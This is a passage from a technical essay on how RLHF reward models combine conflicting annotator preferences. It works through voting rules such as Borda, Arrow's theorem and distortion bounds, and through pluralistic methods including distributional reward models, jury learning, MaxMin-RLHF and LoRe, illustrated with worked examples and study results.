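These results narrow the original claim, but a reward model can still learn from appropriate agreement to favor agreement when the user is wrong. Suppose annotators compare an answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, on 100 prompts. The user is right in 90 of them, and annotators choose agreement 95% of the time. In the other ten the user is wrong, and they choose agreement only 40% of the time. Agreement therefore wins 89.5% of all comparisons. A reward model that can't detect whether the user is right will score the agreeing answer ln(89.5/10.5), or 2.14, higher on every prompt, including the ten where annotators chose disagreement 60% of the time.

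To fix this, the developer needs more prompts in which the user is confidently mistaken, and annotators who know enough to notice the mistake. Collecting more comparisons with the same mix of prompts would not help. The developer can also present the same question with and without the user's opinion, to see whether annotators judge the same two answers differently.

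## Combining the judgements of annotators who disagree

After collecting comparisons, the developer has to turn many people's choices into one set of scores. Most developers do this by pooling the comparisons. Pooling is itself a voting rule, so it decides whose view wins, even though it may not appear to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that pooling ranks answers as the Borda count does.

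### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose annotators compare every pair in a set of answers equally often, and the reward model is free to give each answer any score. Write p(a, c) for the share of annotators who choose answer a over answer c. When training raises a's score slightly, the loss on each pair changes at a rate equal to the predicted share of wins for a minus the observed share. At the best fit these changes cancel out, so for every answer a,

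Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_c))) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The fit therefore reproduces each answer's total wins, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

Suppose answer a has a higher score than answer b. The model then predicts that a does better than b against every other answer and beats b more than half the time, so a's predicted total wins are higher. The predicted and observed totals are equal, so a's observed total is higher too. Ranking the answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda count.

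In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether to tell her religious parents that she has left their faith. Answer A is to tell them soon, B is to wait, and C is never to tell them. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (soon) | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
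| B (wait) | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C (never) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

A beats each rival with 60% support, so voting theorists would call it a Condorcet winner. The fitted model still gives B the highest score, because B wins every comparison with C. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. More data of the same kind would make the developer more certain of the 58% figure without correcting it.

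### The choice of pairs can change the winner

B's lead also depends on how often annotators see each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as either other pair, A and B tie. If they compare A with B ten times as often, A scores 1.55 and B 1.24, so the two have in effect swapped scores even though no annotator's preferences have changed. If C never appears, A leads by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

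Developers seldom choose these frequencies deliberately. The frequencies depend on which answers the language model tends to write and which pairs somebody filters out. A developer who knows them can weight the loss so that every pair counts equally, which restores the Borda order. The rule is then predictable, though B may still not be the right answer.

### When unrecorded differences matter

This conflict between pairs and totals would not arise if all annotators shared one set of scores and their choices differed only through random noise, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute it to "hidden context", their term for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, her mood, the day of the week and the standard she was applying.

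Hidden context is sometimes harmless. The researchers proved that if it adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently, the scores normally rank the answers by their average value to people. It causes problems when it favours particular answers. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need to know about it. A chatbot trained on the pooled preferences of both groups learns to leave the grant out.

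The Borda count has this effect because it gives an answer credit only for its position in each annotator's ranking. An annotator's top answer earns the same credit whether she slightly prefers it or desperately needs it. This also limits the influence of people with extreme views, which can be an advantage. Comparisons often can't reveal an answer's average value. Suppose half of the annotators value an answer at 3 and half at −1, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The annotators split evenly, as they would if the values were 1 and −3, but the average is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

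The same team used Anthropic's comparisons to show how pooling affects trained reward models. Annotators had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness data, so a reward model could predict the standard from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models from Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a chatbot.

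| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model's results were between those of the other two, and it favoured the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The team also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut that share to 13.4% in the better of two versions, which matched annotators on helpfulness 66.2% of the time. However, the relabelling made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original data, and GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labels only 63% of the time when applying the same standard. The experiment shows that pooling can lead a reward model to favour harmful answers, but not how often this happens with commercial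 data.

### Arrow's theorem

Switching to another voting rule will not remove every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings:** the method works whatever combination of rankings people submit.
- **A consistent result:** it always produces a complete collective ranking that contains no circles.
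- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- **No dictator:** no single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting on each pair can give inconsistent results even when every annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

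A reward model gives each answer a number, and numbers always have an order, so it can't produce a circle and has to break some other condition. Pooling breaks independence. In the example about the parents, adding C moves B ahead of A although no annotator has changed their mind about A or B. Whoever supplies the candidate answers can therefore influence the result, even with answers that no annotator ranks first.

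Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, but a method could still work for the combinations people actually have. For example, "soon", "wait" and "never" lie on a line. If each annotator likes an answer less the further it is from her favourite in either direction, majority votes on pairs can't form a circle, apart from complications with ties. The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings. A developer who could measure how strongly people prefer each answer, on a scale that is comparable between people, could add up the strengths. Finally, the theorem assumes that everyone needs the same ranking, but an assistant that can answer different users differently doesn't need a single ranking.

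Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to conclude from such results that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They advise working out which conditions matter for the decision at hand. Independence matters a good deal when an AI company writes the candidate answers, and less when the answers already cover what people want.

### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

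An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theory often assumes that every voter ranks them all. Dai and Fleisig point out that annotators, by contrast, see only a sample of the endless possible answers. Each annotator judges a few answers, and only a few annotators judge each one. The reward model must then score answers that nobody has judged.

Majorities are hard to find because most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single judge. A 60 to 40 split could exist only across many pairs that the reward model treated as alike. The base model therefore affects which annotators' judgements are combined. If it treats a question about leaving a religion like one about leaving a job, annotators who prefer blunt career advice will also influence how the reward model scores advice about leaving a religion.

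Dai and Fleisig divide the task into combining people's preferences and generalising from the answers they judged to new ones. They argue that research on RLHF had dealt almost entirely with generalising. They also adapt some of the voting conditions to this task. Their version of unanimity covers answers and people absent from the training data, and ignores preferences smaller than a chosen margin. Other conditions, such as the rule that an option most voters rank first must win, don't apply, because a reward model isn't meant to choose a single winner.

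### Unanimous choices that a reward model can reverse

The Borda count always respects unanimity, since an answer that everyone ranks above another wins more comparisons. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward model can't set each answer's score independently. They studied linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. A reward model works this way if training changes only its final layer.

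They tested such models against two conditions, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires a model to rank one response above another if every annotator prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency applies when the majority's choices on every pair fit together into a ranking, and requires the model to produce that ranking if it can. Linear models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can fail both conditions.

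The proof uses six answers, each described by two features, which could be bluntness and detail. Suppose 60% of annotators value each point of bluntness at 1 and each point of detail at 3, while the other 40% value bluntness at −1 and don't care about detail.

| Answer | Bluntness | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 |
| D′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| E′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |
| F′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

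Everyone prefers F′ to F. The majority loses 0.1 because F′ is less blunt but gains 0.15 from the extra detail, and the minority gains 0.1 from the reduced bluntness. If annotators compare all the pairs equally often and always choose the answer they value more, the best fit gives bluntness a weight of about 0.22 and detail about 0.09. F′ then scores about 0.02 lower than F, even though every annotator prefers it.

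F and F′ are so alike that any moderate weights give them nearly the same score, and comparing them therefore has little effect on the loss. The fit depends mainly on the larger differences between D, E and F, and bluntness alone explains most of these differences.

Ge and colleagues also designed a method that meets both conditions. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by a majority (its Copeland score). It then fills the ranking from the top down, choosing the answer with the highest score for each position, provided some set of weights could produce the ranking so far and no answer ends up above one that everybody prefers to it. The result is still a linear reward model. A simpler fix is to train on the majority's choice for each pair instead of on every individual choice. This guarantees majority consistency but can still reverse a unanimous preference.

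The researchers stress that these results are theoretical, and they did not test the method on a language model. The reversal in the example is also tiny, since a gap of 0.02 means the model predicts an almost even split. With a margin like the one Dai and Fleisig propose, a developer might treat it as a tie. The proof shows that a linear model can rank two nearly identical answers in the wrong order, but not that trained reward models reverse large unanimous preferences. Developers who train all of a model's layers also give it more flexibility than the theorem assumes. Researchers are still working on the linear case. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model and examines what is lost by imposing the two conditions, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies a setting based on distances between people and answers.

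### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

A method can break one of these conditions and still serve people well on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss directly. In their model, each person gives every answer a utility u between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

A higher β means people's choices follow their utilities more reliably. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any language model could deliver to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility that was possible.

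If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many candidate answers, even with an unlimited number of people. For pooling, if the language model may move as far as it likes from its starting point, the researchers proved a ceiling equal to the square of this figure.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Ceiling for pooling |
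|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Reliable choices make things worse because, when everyone always picks the answer they value more, the data contain only the order of their preferences. When choices are noisy, someone who barely cares will often switch between two answers, and the switching shows how weak the preference is.

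A case with β = 5 shows where the unavoidable loss comes from. About 2.5% of people value one answer at 1 and each of the others at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison splits 50 to 50, because the strong preferences of a few people exactly offset the faint preferences of many. The first answer's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other, but nothing in the data identifies it.

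An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the unavoidable minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, rather than giving each answer a single score. In the parents example, it would always give A. For large β, pooling's worst case is at least about twice as bad as that of Nash learning.

The gap grows much wider once the developer limits how far the language model can drift from its starting point, as RLHF normally does. Suppose β is 10 and three people in 10,000 value answer Y at 1 and answers X and Z at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. Y beats Z in 0.035% of comparisons, and X beats Z in 0.027%. If almost all the comparisons involve Z, Y therefore scores slightly higher than X. If the starting model almost never writes Z and the limit on drift stops it from learning to, the trained model will choose Y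 over X, although people value X over 300 times as much on average.

That example needs a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooling can be when the two match. A mismatch this extreme is unlikely for InstructGPT, because its annotators compared answers from OpenAI's own models. In practice, the compared answers should be close to what the model will produce. Gölz and colleagues also warn about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. When a system picks pairs in a correlated way like this, the possible loss from pooling has no upper limit that depends on β alone.

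Even the Nash method protects only the population's average, so a particular group may do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee to many overlapping groups by letting the model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary Nash method, which means that group got about 93% of what its best single mixture of coffees would have given it, up from 78%. The method requires the developer to know each user's groups, and coffee is a much simpler subject than advice about parents.

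### Annotators who vote strategically

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that pooling gives annotators the same incentive. In the example about the parents, the 60 annotators who favour telling them soon could pretend to prefer "never" to "wait". If just over 20 of them do this, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins.

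The 60 annotators on the other side can respond by all placing B last, which leaves A with 1.2 wins, C with 1.0 and B with 0.8. The other 40 can no longer make B win by themselves, but they can stop A from winning by also ranking C above B. C then comes first with 1.4 wins. The chatbot would advise the user never to tell her parents, which is no annotator's true first choice and the true last choice of 60 of the 100.

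A different rule wouldn't remove the incentive completely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks one winner from three or more possible winners can reward somebody for lying about their ranking, unless it uses chance or lets one person decide the outcome.

Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is less of a concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a set of scores. Each annotator also sees only a few pairs and doesn't know how others chose. They cite work by Hardt and others in which about 10% of the people supplying data for a simple classifier had to coordinate to change its output substantially. That would take a very large conspiracy among ChatGPT's users but only four of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors, although contractors have little to gain from changing the model.

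The risk seems greater when an organised group cares about the outcome, as in a public consultation on how a chatbot discusses abortion. Paid annotators probably misreport more often for the reason the Venezuelan workers described: they choose the answer the checking software will accept to keep their jobs.

### Choosing a rule deliberately

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory to decide how to combine conflicting feedback. Rachel Freedman, a co-author, writes in a later paper that part of their argument was that pooling is already a social choice, whether or not the developer thinks of it as one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about every method of training on preferences. If so, a developer who pools by default has chosen the Borda count without considering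 the alternatives.

In that later paper, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) tested how much the choice of voting rule matters. She simulated annotators with values typical of the sixteenth, twentieth or twenty-first century, fitted a small reward model to each one, and had juries of 30 of these models rank answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. She then counted the rankings under four rules: the Borda count, Copeland's rule (the answer with the highest Copeland score wins), plurality (the answer with the most first places wins) and instant runoff. Instant runoff repeatedly drops the answer with the fewest first places and counts its supporters' next choices, until one answer is left.

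When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules chose the same answer in seven of nine cases. With juries drawn equally from all three centuries, they agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which count more than first places, most often chose the favourite of the jury from the middle century, the twentieth. Freedman specified the simulated values by hand and used only three questions, so the experiment illustrates how rules can differ but gives little evidence of how often they would with real annotators.

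This tendency to find the middle is also the best defence of pooling. In the example about the parents, "wait" is the first or second choice of all 100 annotators, while 40 of them think "soon" is the worst answer. Whether the compromise serves people better depends on how strongly they feel. Suppose the 60 value "soon" at 1 and "wait" at 0.8, and the 40 value "wait" at 1 and "soon" at 0. "Wait" then averages 0.88 and "soon" 0.60. But if the rankings and the other values stay the same while the 60 value "wait" at only 0.1 and the 40 value "soon" at 0.9, "soon" averages 0.96 and "wait" 0.46.

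The political theorist David Miller argued in 1992 that the Borda count often works well but that some key moral decisions may call for majority rule. Dai and Fleisig connect this to the difference between preferences, which an assistant can adapt to each user, and judgements that must apply to everyone. They also mention simulations by Benade and others suggesting that the Borda count may be close to the best available rule for producing a full ranking. A reward model provides something closer to a full ranking than to a single winner.

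For most prompts the choice of rule probably matters little, because annotators largely agree or their differences are unsystematic. A developer can find the exceptions by having many annotators judge every pair of answers to a contested prompt and counting the results under several rules. If the rules produce different winners, someone has to decide whether the assistant should give a compromise answer, follow the majority, or set out both options and leave the decision to the user. Such counts are expensive, since asking 100 annotators to judge the three pairs in the example about the parents would cost at least $300 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison.

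## Keeping disagreement in the reward model

A voting rule turns divided opinions into one ranking. A developer can instead train a reward model that keeps some record of the disagreement, and decide later how the assistant should respond to it. This takes more data than pooling opinions does, and whether the extra data is worth collecting depends on why people disagreed. If two annotators chose differently because one of them missed a mistake, the developer only needs to correct a label.

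### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that kept each annotator's judgement. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, marking a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

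The researchers read 100 of these divided pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
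| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claiming to be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |

These percentages are rough. When three of the researchers classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, their chance-corrected agreement with one another was just under 0.6.

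Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports that, but the most common preferences concern length and layout, which have little to do with moral values. Conflicts over refusals appear mostly in MultiPref, which took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The developer's choice of prompts therefore strongly affects how often annotators' values clash.

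When disagreement comes from an error, someone with the time and knowledge to check the facts should take a second look. When it comes from an unclear prompt, only the user has the missing information. One prompt in HelpSteer2 told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. Asking 50 more annotators wouldn't reveal which of these the user wanted, but a short question to the user would. Differences over length are also easy to settle, because users can choose a setting. Only differences in values require the developer to decide whose judgement should count, or whether different users should get different answers.

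### Standard reward models and divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when annotators are divided between them. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's choice. Both kinds of model scored the two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

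The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify pairs on which annotators had strong, opposing preferences. Given one such pair and one on which annotators agreed, guessing would pick out the divided pair 50% of the time. With the Bradley-Terry models, choosing the pair with the smaller gap was correct 44% to 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% to 49% on HelpSteer2. With a much larger reward model from Nvidia, it was correct 40% of the time, so that model's gaps tended to be larger when annotators were divided.

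A reward model trained only on one pair that split annotators evenly would give both answers the same score, but a real reward model also generalises from other pairs. If annotators usually prefer detailed answers, it will probably score the more detailed answer well above the other, even on a prompt where half of them wanted something brief.

AI models that judge chatbots have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. The team also examined the 50 prompts that seemed most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured the complying answer. In six others, one chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other answer in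 five. Training an assistant to ask such questions could therefore lower its benchmark results.

### Predicting a range of scores

The example about the religious parents shows how the alternatives differ. As before, 60 of 100 annotators rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. Suppose each annotator's first choice is worth 2 to them, their second 1 and their last 0.

| Answer | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average | Lowest |
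|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (soon) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B (wait) | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| C (never) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. Here it would still give B the highest average, but it would also show that opinions of A vary twice as much as opinions of B (standard deviations of 0.98 and 0.49). The developer could treat the wider spread as a warning, or judge each answer by the low end of its range, which also favours B. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the low end in their jailbreak experiment.

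Zhang and colleagues trained a version that also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It treats the score gap between two answers as a bell curve. The area under the curve within 0.5 of zero is the predicted share of ties, the areas between 0.5 and 1.5 on either side are the shares of slight preferences, and the areas beyond 1.5 are the shares of significant preferences. Training adjusts the curves until these shares match the annotators' labels.

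The width of the curve can separate two cases that look the same under an ordinary score. If people find two goldfish poems equally good, the average gap is 0 and the curve is narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 90% ties. If people are firmly split over what to tell the parents, the average gap is also 0 but the curve is wide. With a standard deviation of 2, the model predicts only 20% ties and about 23% significant preferences in each direction.

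On real annotators' judgements, this version picked out the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the ordinary reward models did. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 picked out the divided pair more often on HelpSteer2, at 65%, but was slightly worse at predicting preferences. These gains are modest. A developer could reasonably use such a model to decide which prompts need more annotators, but it makes too many mistakes to discard pairs automatically.

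Distributional models learn most from several judgements of the same pair. InstructGPT's data mostly lacked these, but the Community Alignment dataset has them for some of its prompts.

### Choosing a jury

A spread shows how much people disagree but not who disagrees. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted labels count. The system learns to predict each annotator's label for any new text. The developer then sets the composition of a jury, such as six men and six women with a given racial mix, and the system fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset. It averages their predicted labels, repeats this for many juries drawn the same way, and takes the median of the averages.

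The jury's composition can change with the subject, so that religious jurors judge comments about religion. The software can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows a developer how much the outcome depends on who is seated. In the example about the parents, a jury of 12 that mirrors the population has seven members from the larger group and five from the smaller, and B wins with an average of 1.42 to A's 1.17. The two tie when the larger group has eight seats, and A wins when it has nine.

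Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in a large toxicity dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave everyone the same prediction.

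So the choice of jury affects results for real annotators' labels, but the task was rating comments rather than comparing AI answers. The accuracy also may not carry over to other data. When Xu and colleagues tested jury learning on five datasets of ratings, it was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the largest dataset, which contained toxic comments.

A jury needs data with annotator IDs, enough labels from each annotator to predict their judgements, and a record of any trait the developer wants to use to select jurors.

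### Protecting the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) borrow from egalitarian ethics the principle of choosing whatever is best for the worst-off group. The method doesn't require data on people's age or race, because it identifies the groups from the choices people make.

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
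2. Software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices.
3. Each reward model trains on the choices of the annotators assigned to it. The software repeats the assignment and the training until the groups settle.
4. During reinforcement learning, the software repeatedly checks which group's reward model gives the language model the lowest score, and trains the language model to raise that score.

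If the assistant must always give the same answer about the parents, this rule selects B, because B's lowest value is 1, while A and C each leave one group with 0. A language model can also vary its answers. If it gave A a third of the time and B the rest, both groups would average 1.33. The rule ranks this mix above always giving B because the lowest average rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the smaller group's average falls from 2 to 1.33. But most users would probably not want advice about their families to depend on chance.

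Comparing groups' scores is also difficult because a Bradley-Terry model fits equally well if the developer adds the same number to every score. If the developer adds 2 to all of the smaller group's scores, A is worth 2 to each group, while B is worth 1 to the larger group and 4 to the smaller. The rule now picks A, although nobody's preferences have changed. The developer therefore has to choose and defend a common reference point, such as the starting model's answers, from which to measure each group's gains.

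Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on groups that GPT-4 simulated by following opposing instructions. They first trained one reward model on the groups' pooled choices. When the two groups were equal in size, the model predicted their choices 67% and 70% of the time. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

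In all three comparisons with equal-sized groups, the worst-off rule did better for both groups than pooling. In one, answers from the model trained with the worst-off rule beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's, compared with 56.0% and 52.0% after pooling. But the test used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers also designed the annotators to fall neatly into two groups, and real people may not.

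### Mixing shared reward functions

A developer could train a separate reward model for each person, but most people supply too few comparisons. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead learn a few reward functions that everybody shares, and describe each person by how much weight she gives to each one. Her score for an answer is

r = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B

where R₁ to R_B are the shared functions' scores for that answer, and her weights w₁ to w_B are zero or more and add up to 1. Training fits the functions and everyone's weights together. For a new person, the developer freezes the functions and fits only her weights. The researchers' base model describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, so even a simple personal reward model would have 4,096 weights to learn, while LoRe has only as many as there are shared functions.

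Suppose the shared functions are the two groups' values from the example. Weights can then describe a person as a mixture of the groups, which a group label cannot do. A person with weight w on the larger group's function and 1 − w on the smaller group's scores A at 2w and B at 2 − w, so she gets A only if w is above two-thirds. Someone who belongs fully to the larger group gets A, while someone who is halfway between the groups or fully in the smaller one gets B.

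The table shows how often LoRe predicted real annotators' choices on new pairs, compared with one pooled reward model built from the same base.

| Data | People | Pooled | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per training annotator | 40 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per training annotator | 40 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM conversations | 1,286 | 62.5% | 71.0% |
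| Simulated users with very different tastes | 2,000 | 86.4% | 93.8% |

On the summaries, half of LoRe's advantage disappeared when each training annotator supplied 150 choices instead of 100, so part of the benefit may come from using scarce data more efficiently. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the advantage can't be very large on this dataset. For the five annotators who had judged the most summaries, the majority's choice matched each person's own 81% to 87% of the time. People probably repeat their own choices at most about 90% of the time, so even a perfect personal model could gain only about three to nine percentage points over the majority's choice.

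PRISM's participants were far more varied and had no guidelines, so a bigger gain there is plausible. But LoRe had only about four comparisons from each person, and it predicted the preferences of new people as accurately as those of people in its training data, at 71.0% for both. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators effectively. A result this good from so little data needs independent replication.

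Dong and colleagues also compared eight methods, not including LoRe, on three datasets, two of them synthetic. Training a separate reward model for each person was hard to beat when people supplied plenty of data. The best method that shared information between people improved on it by up to 6%.

All these tests measure how well a reward model predicts choices between existing answers. Bose and colleagues point out that nobody can go back to the people in an old dataset and ask them to judge newly written answers. Higher accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence that users would prefer a personalised assistant.

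| Method | Data needed | Answer about the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | Several judgements per pair, ideally with strength | B, with a warning that A is divisive |
| Jury | Annotator IDs, traits and many labels each | Depends on the seats |
| Worst-off group | Annotator IDs, several choices each and a common reference point | B, if the answer can't vary |
| Personal mixture | Annotator IDs, and some choices from each user | A for the larger group, B for the smaller |

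None of these methods can recover a preference that the candidate answers gave annotators no chance to express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, make this point about both personal models and voting methods.

### Updating the jury as values change

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, which Freedman proposed in May 2026, combines several of these ideas. A developer learns shared reward functions as in LoRe and fits a set of weights for each annotator. When a user asks a question, a language model writes several different answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. As society's values change, the developer recruits new annotators, asks them a small set of the original questions and adds their reward models to the jury pool. The shared functions stay fixed, so each update only requires fitting the new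 annotators' weights.

Freedman prefers instant runoff as the voting rule because language models often write near-duplicate answers, which would split votes between them under a simpler rule. She also allows negative weights, so a juror can dislike what a shared function rewards. LoRe's weights can't represent that dislike unless another function rewards the opposite.

Her experiment with simulated annotators from three centuries tested only part of this design. The fitted reward models put pairs of answers in the same order as the annotators' true values 86% to 91% of the time. But Freedman supplied the shared functions herself, taking six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The simulated annotators valued only those six concerns, and each answer came with a ready-made score for each. The experiment therefore shows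 that the fitting and voting steps work when the right functions are already known, but not that a developer could learn functions from today's annotators that would still describe people decades later.

She also proved a limit on how far a jury can drift from the current population. The error is at most the sum of three parts: mistakes in fitting jurors' weights, the luck of who was recruited, and staleness. If the jury includes everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ per round, staleness adds at most

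(ω − 1) × δ / 2

With δ at 0.02, drawing a jury from 11 rounds can add as much as 0.1 to the error, while using only the latest round adds nothing but leaves far fewer jurors. At the rate Freedman expects, halving the recruitment error with six shared functions would take more than 32 times as many jurors. The bound measures distance only within the original functions, so if people came to care about something those functions don't capture, the measured error could be zero even though the jury did not reflect the new concern.

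### Objections to group and personal models

Group labels can encourage stereotypes. A developer who reserves two seats for Black women may treat those jurors as speaking for all Black women, although background predicts individual judgements poorly. Jury learning reduces this risk by predicting each juror separately, so members of a group can disagree. The worst-off rule and LoRe use people's choices instead of demographic labels. But groups found in the data can also mislead. Someone still has to choose how many groups there are, and the worst-off rule gives a group of 1% as much protection as a group of 99%.

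Small groups also supply little data. The largest dataset that Xu and colleagues used has 17,172 annotators but 2,535 combinations of traits, or about seven people per combination. Personal models also have little data on each new user. If the values in the example are Bradley-Terry scores, a member of the larger group will choose B over A 27% of the time by chance. A developer who inferred that person's group from one such comparison would often be wrong, and one who used the majority of five would still be wrong 12% of the time. It is safer to start from the pooled scores and move away from them gradually as the user makes more choices.

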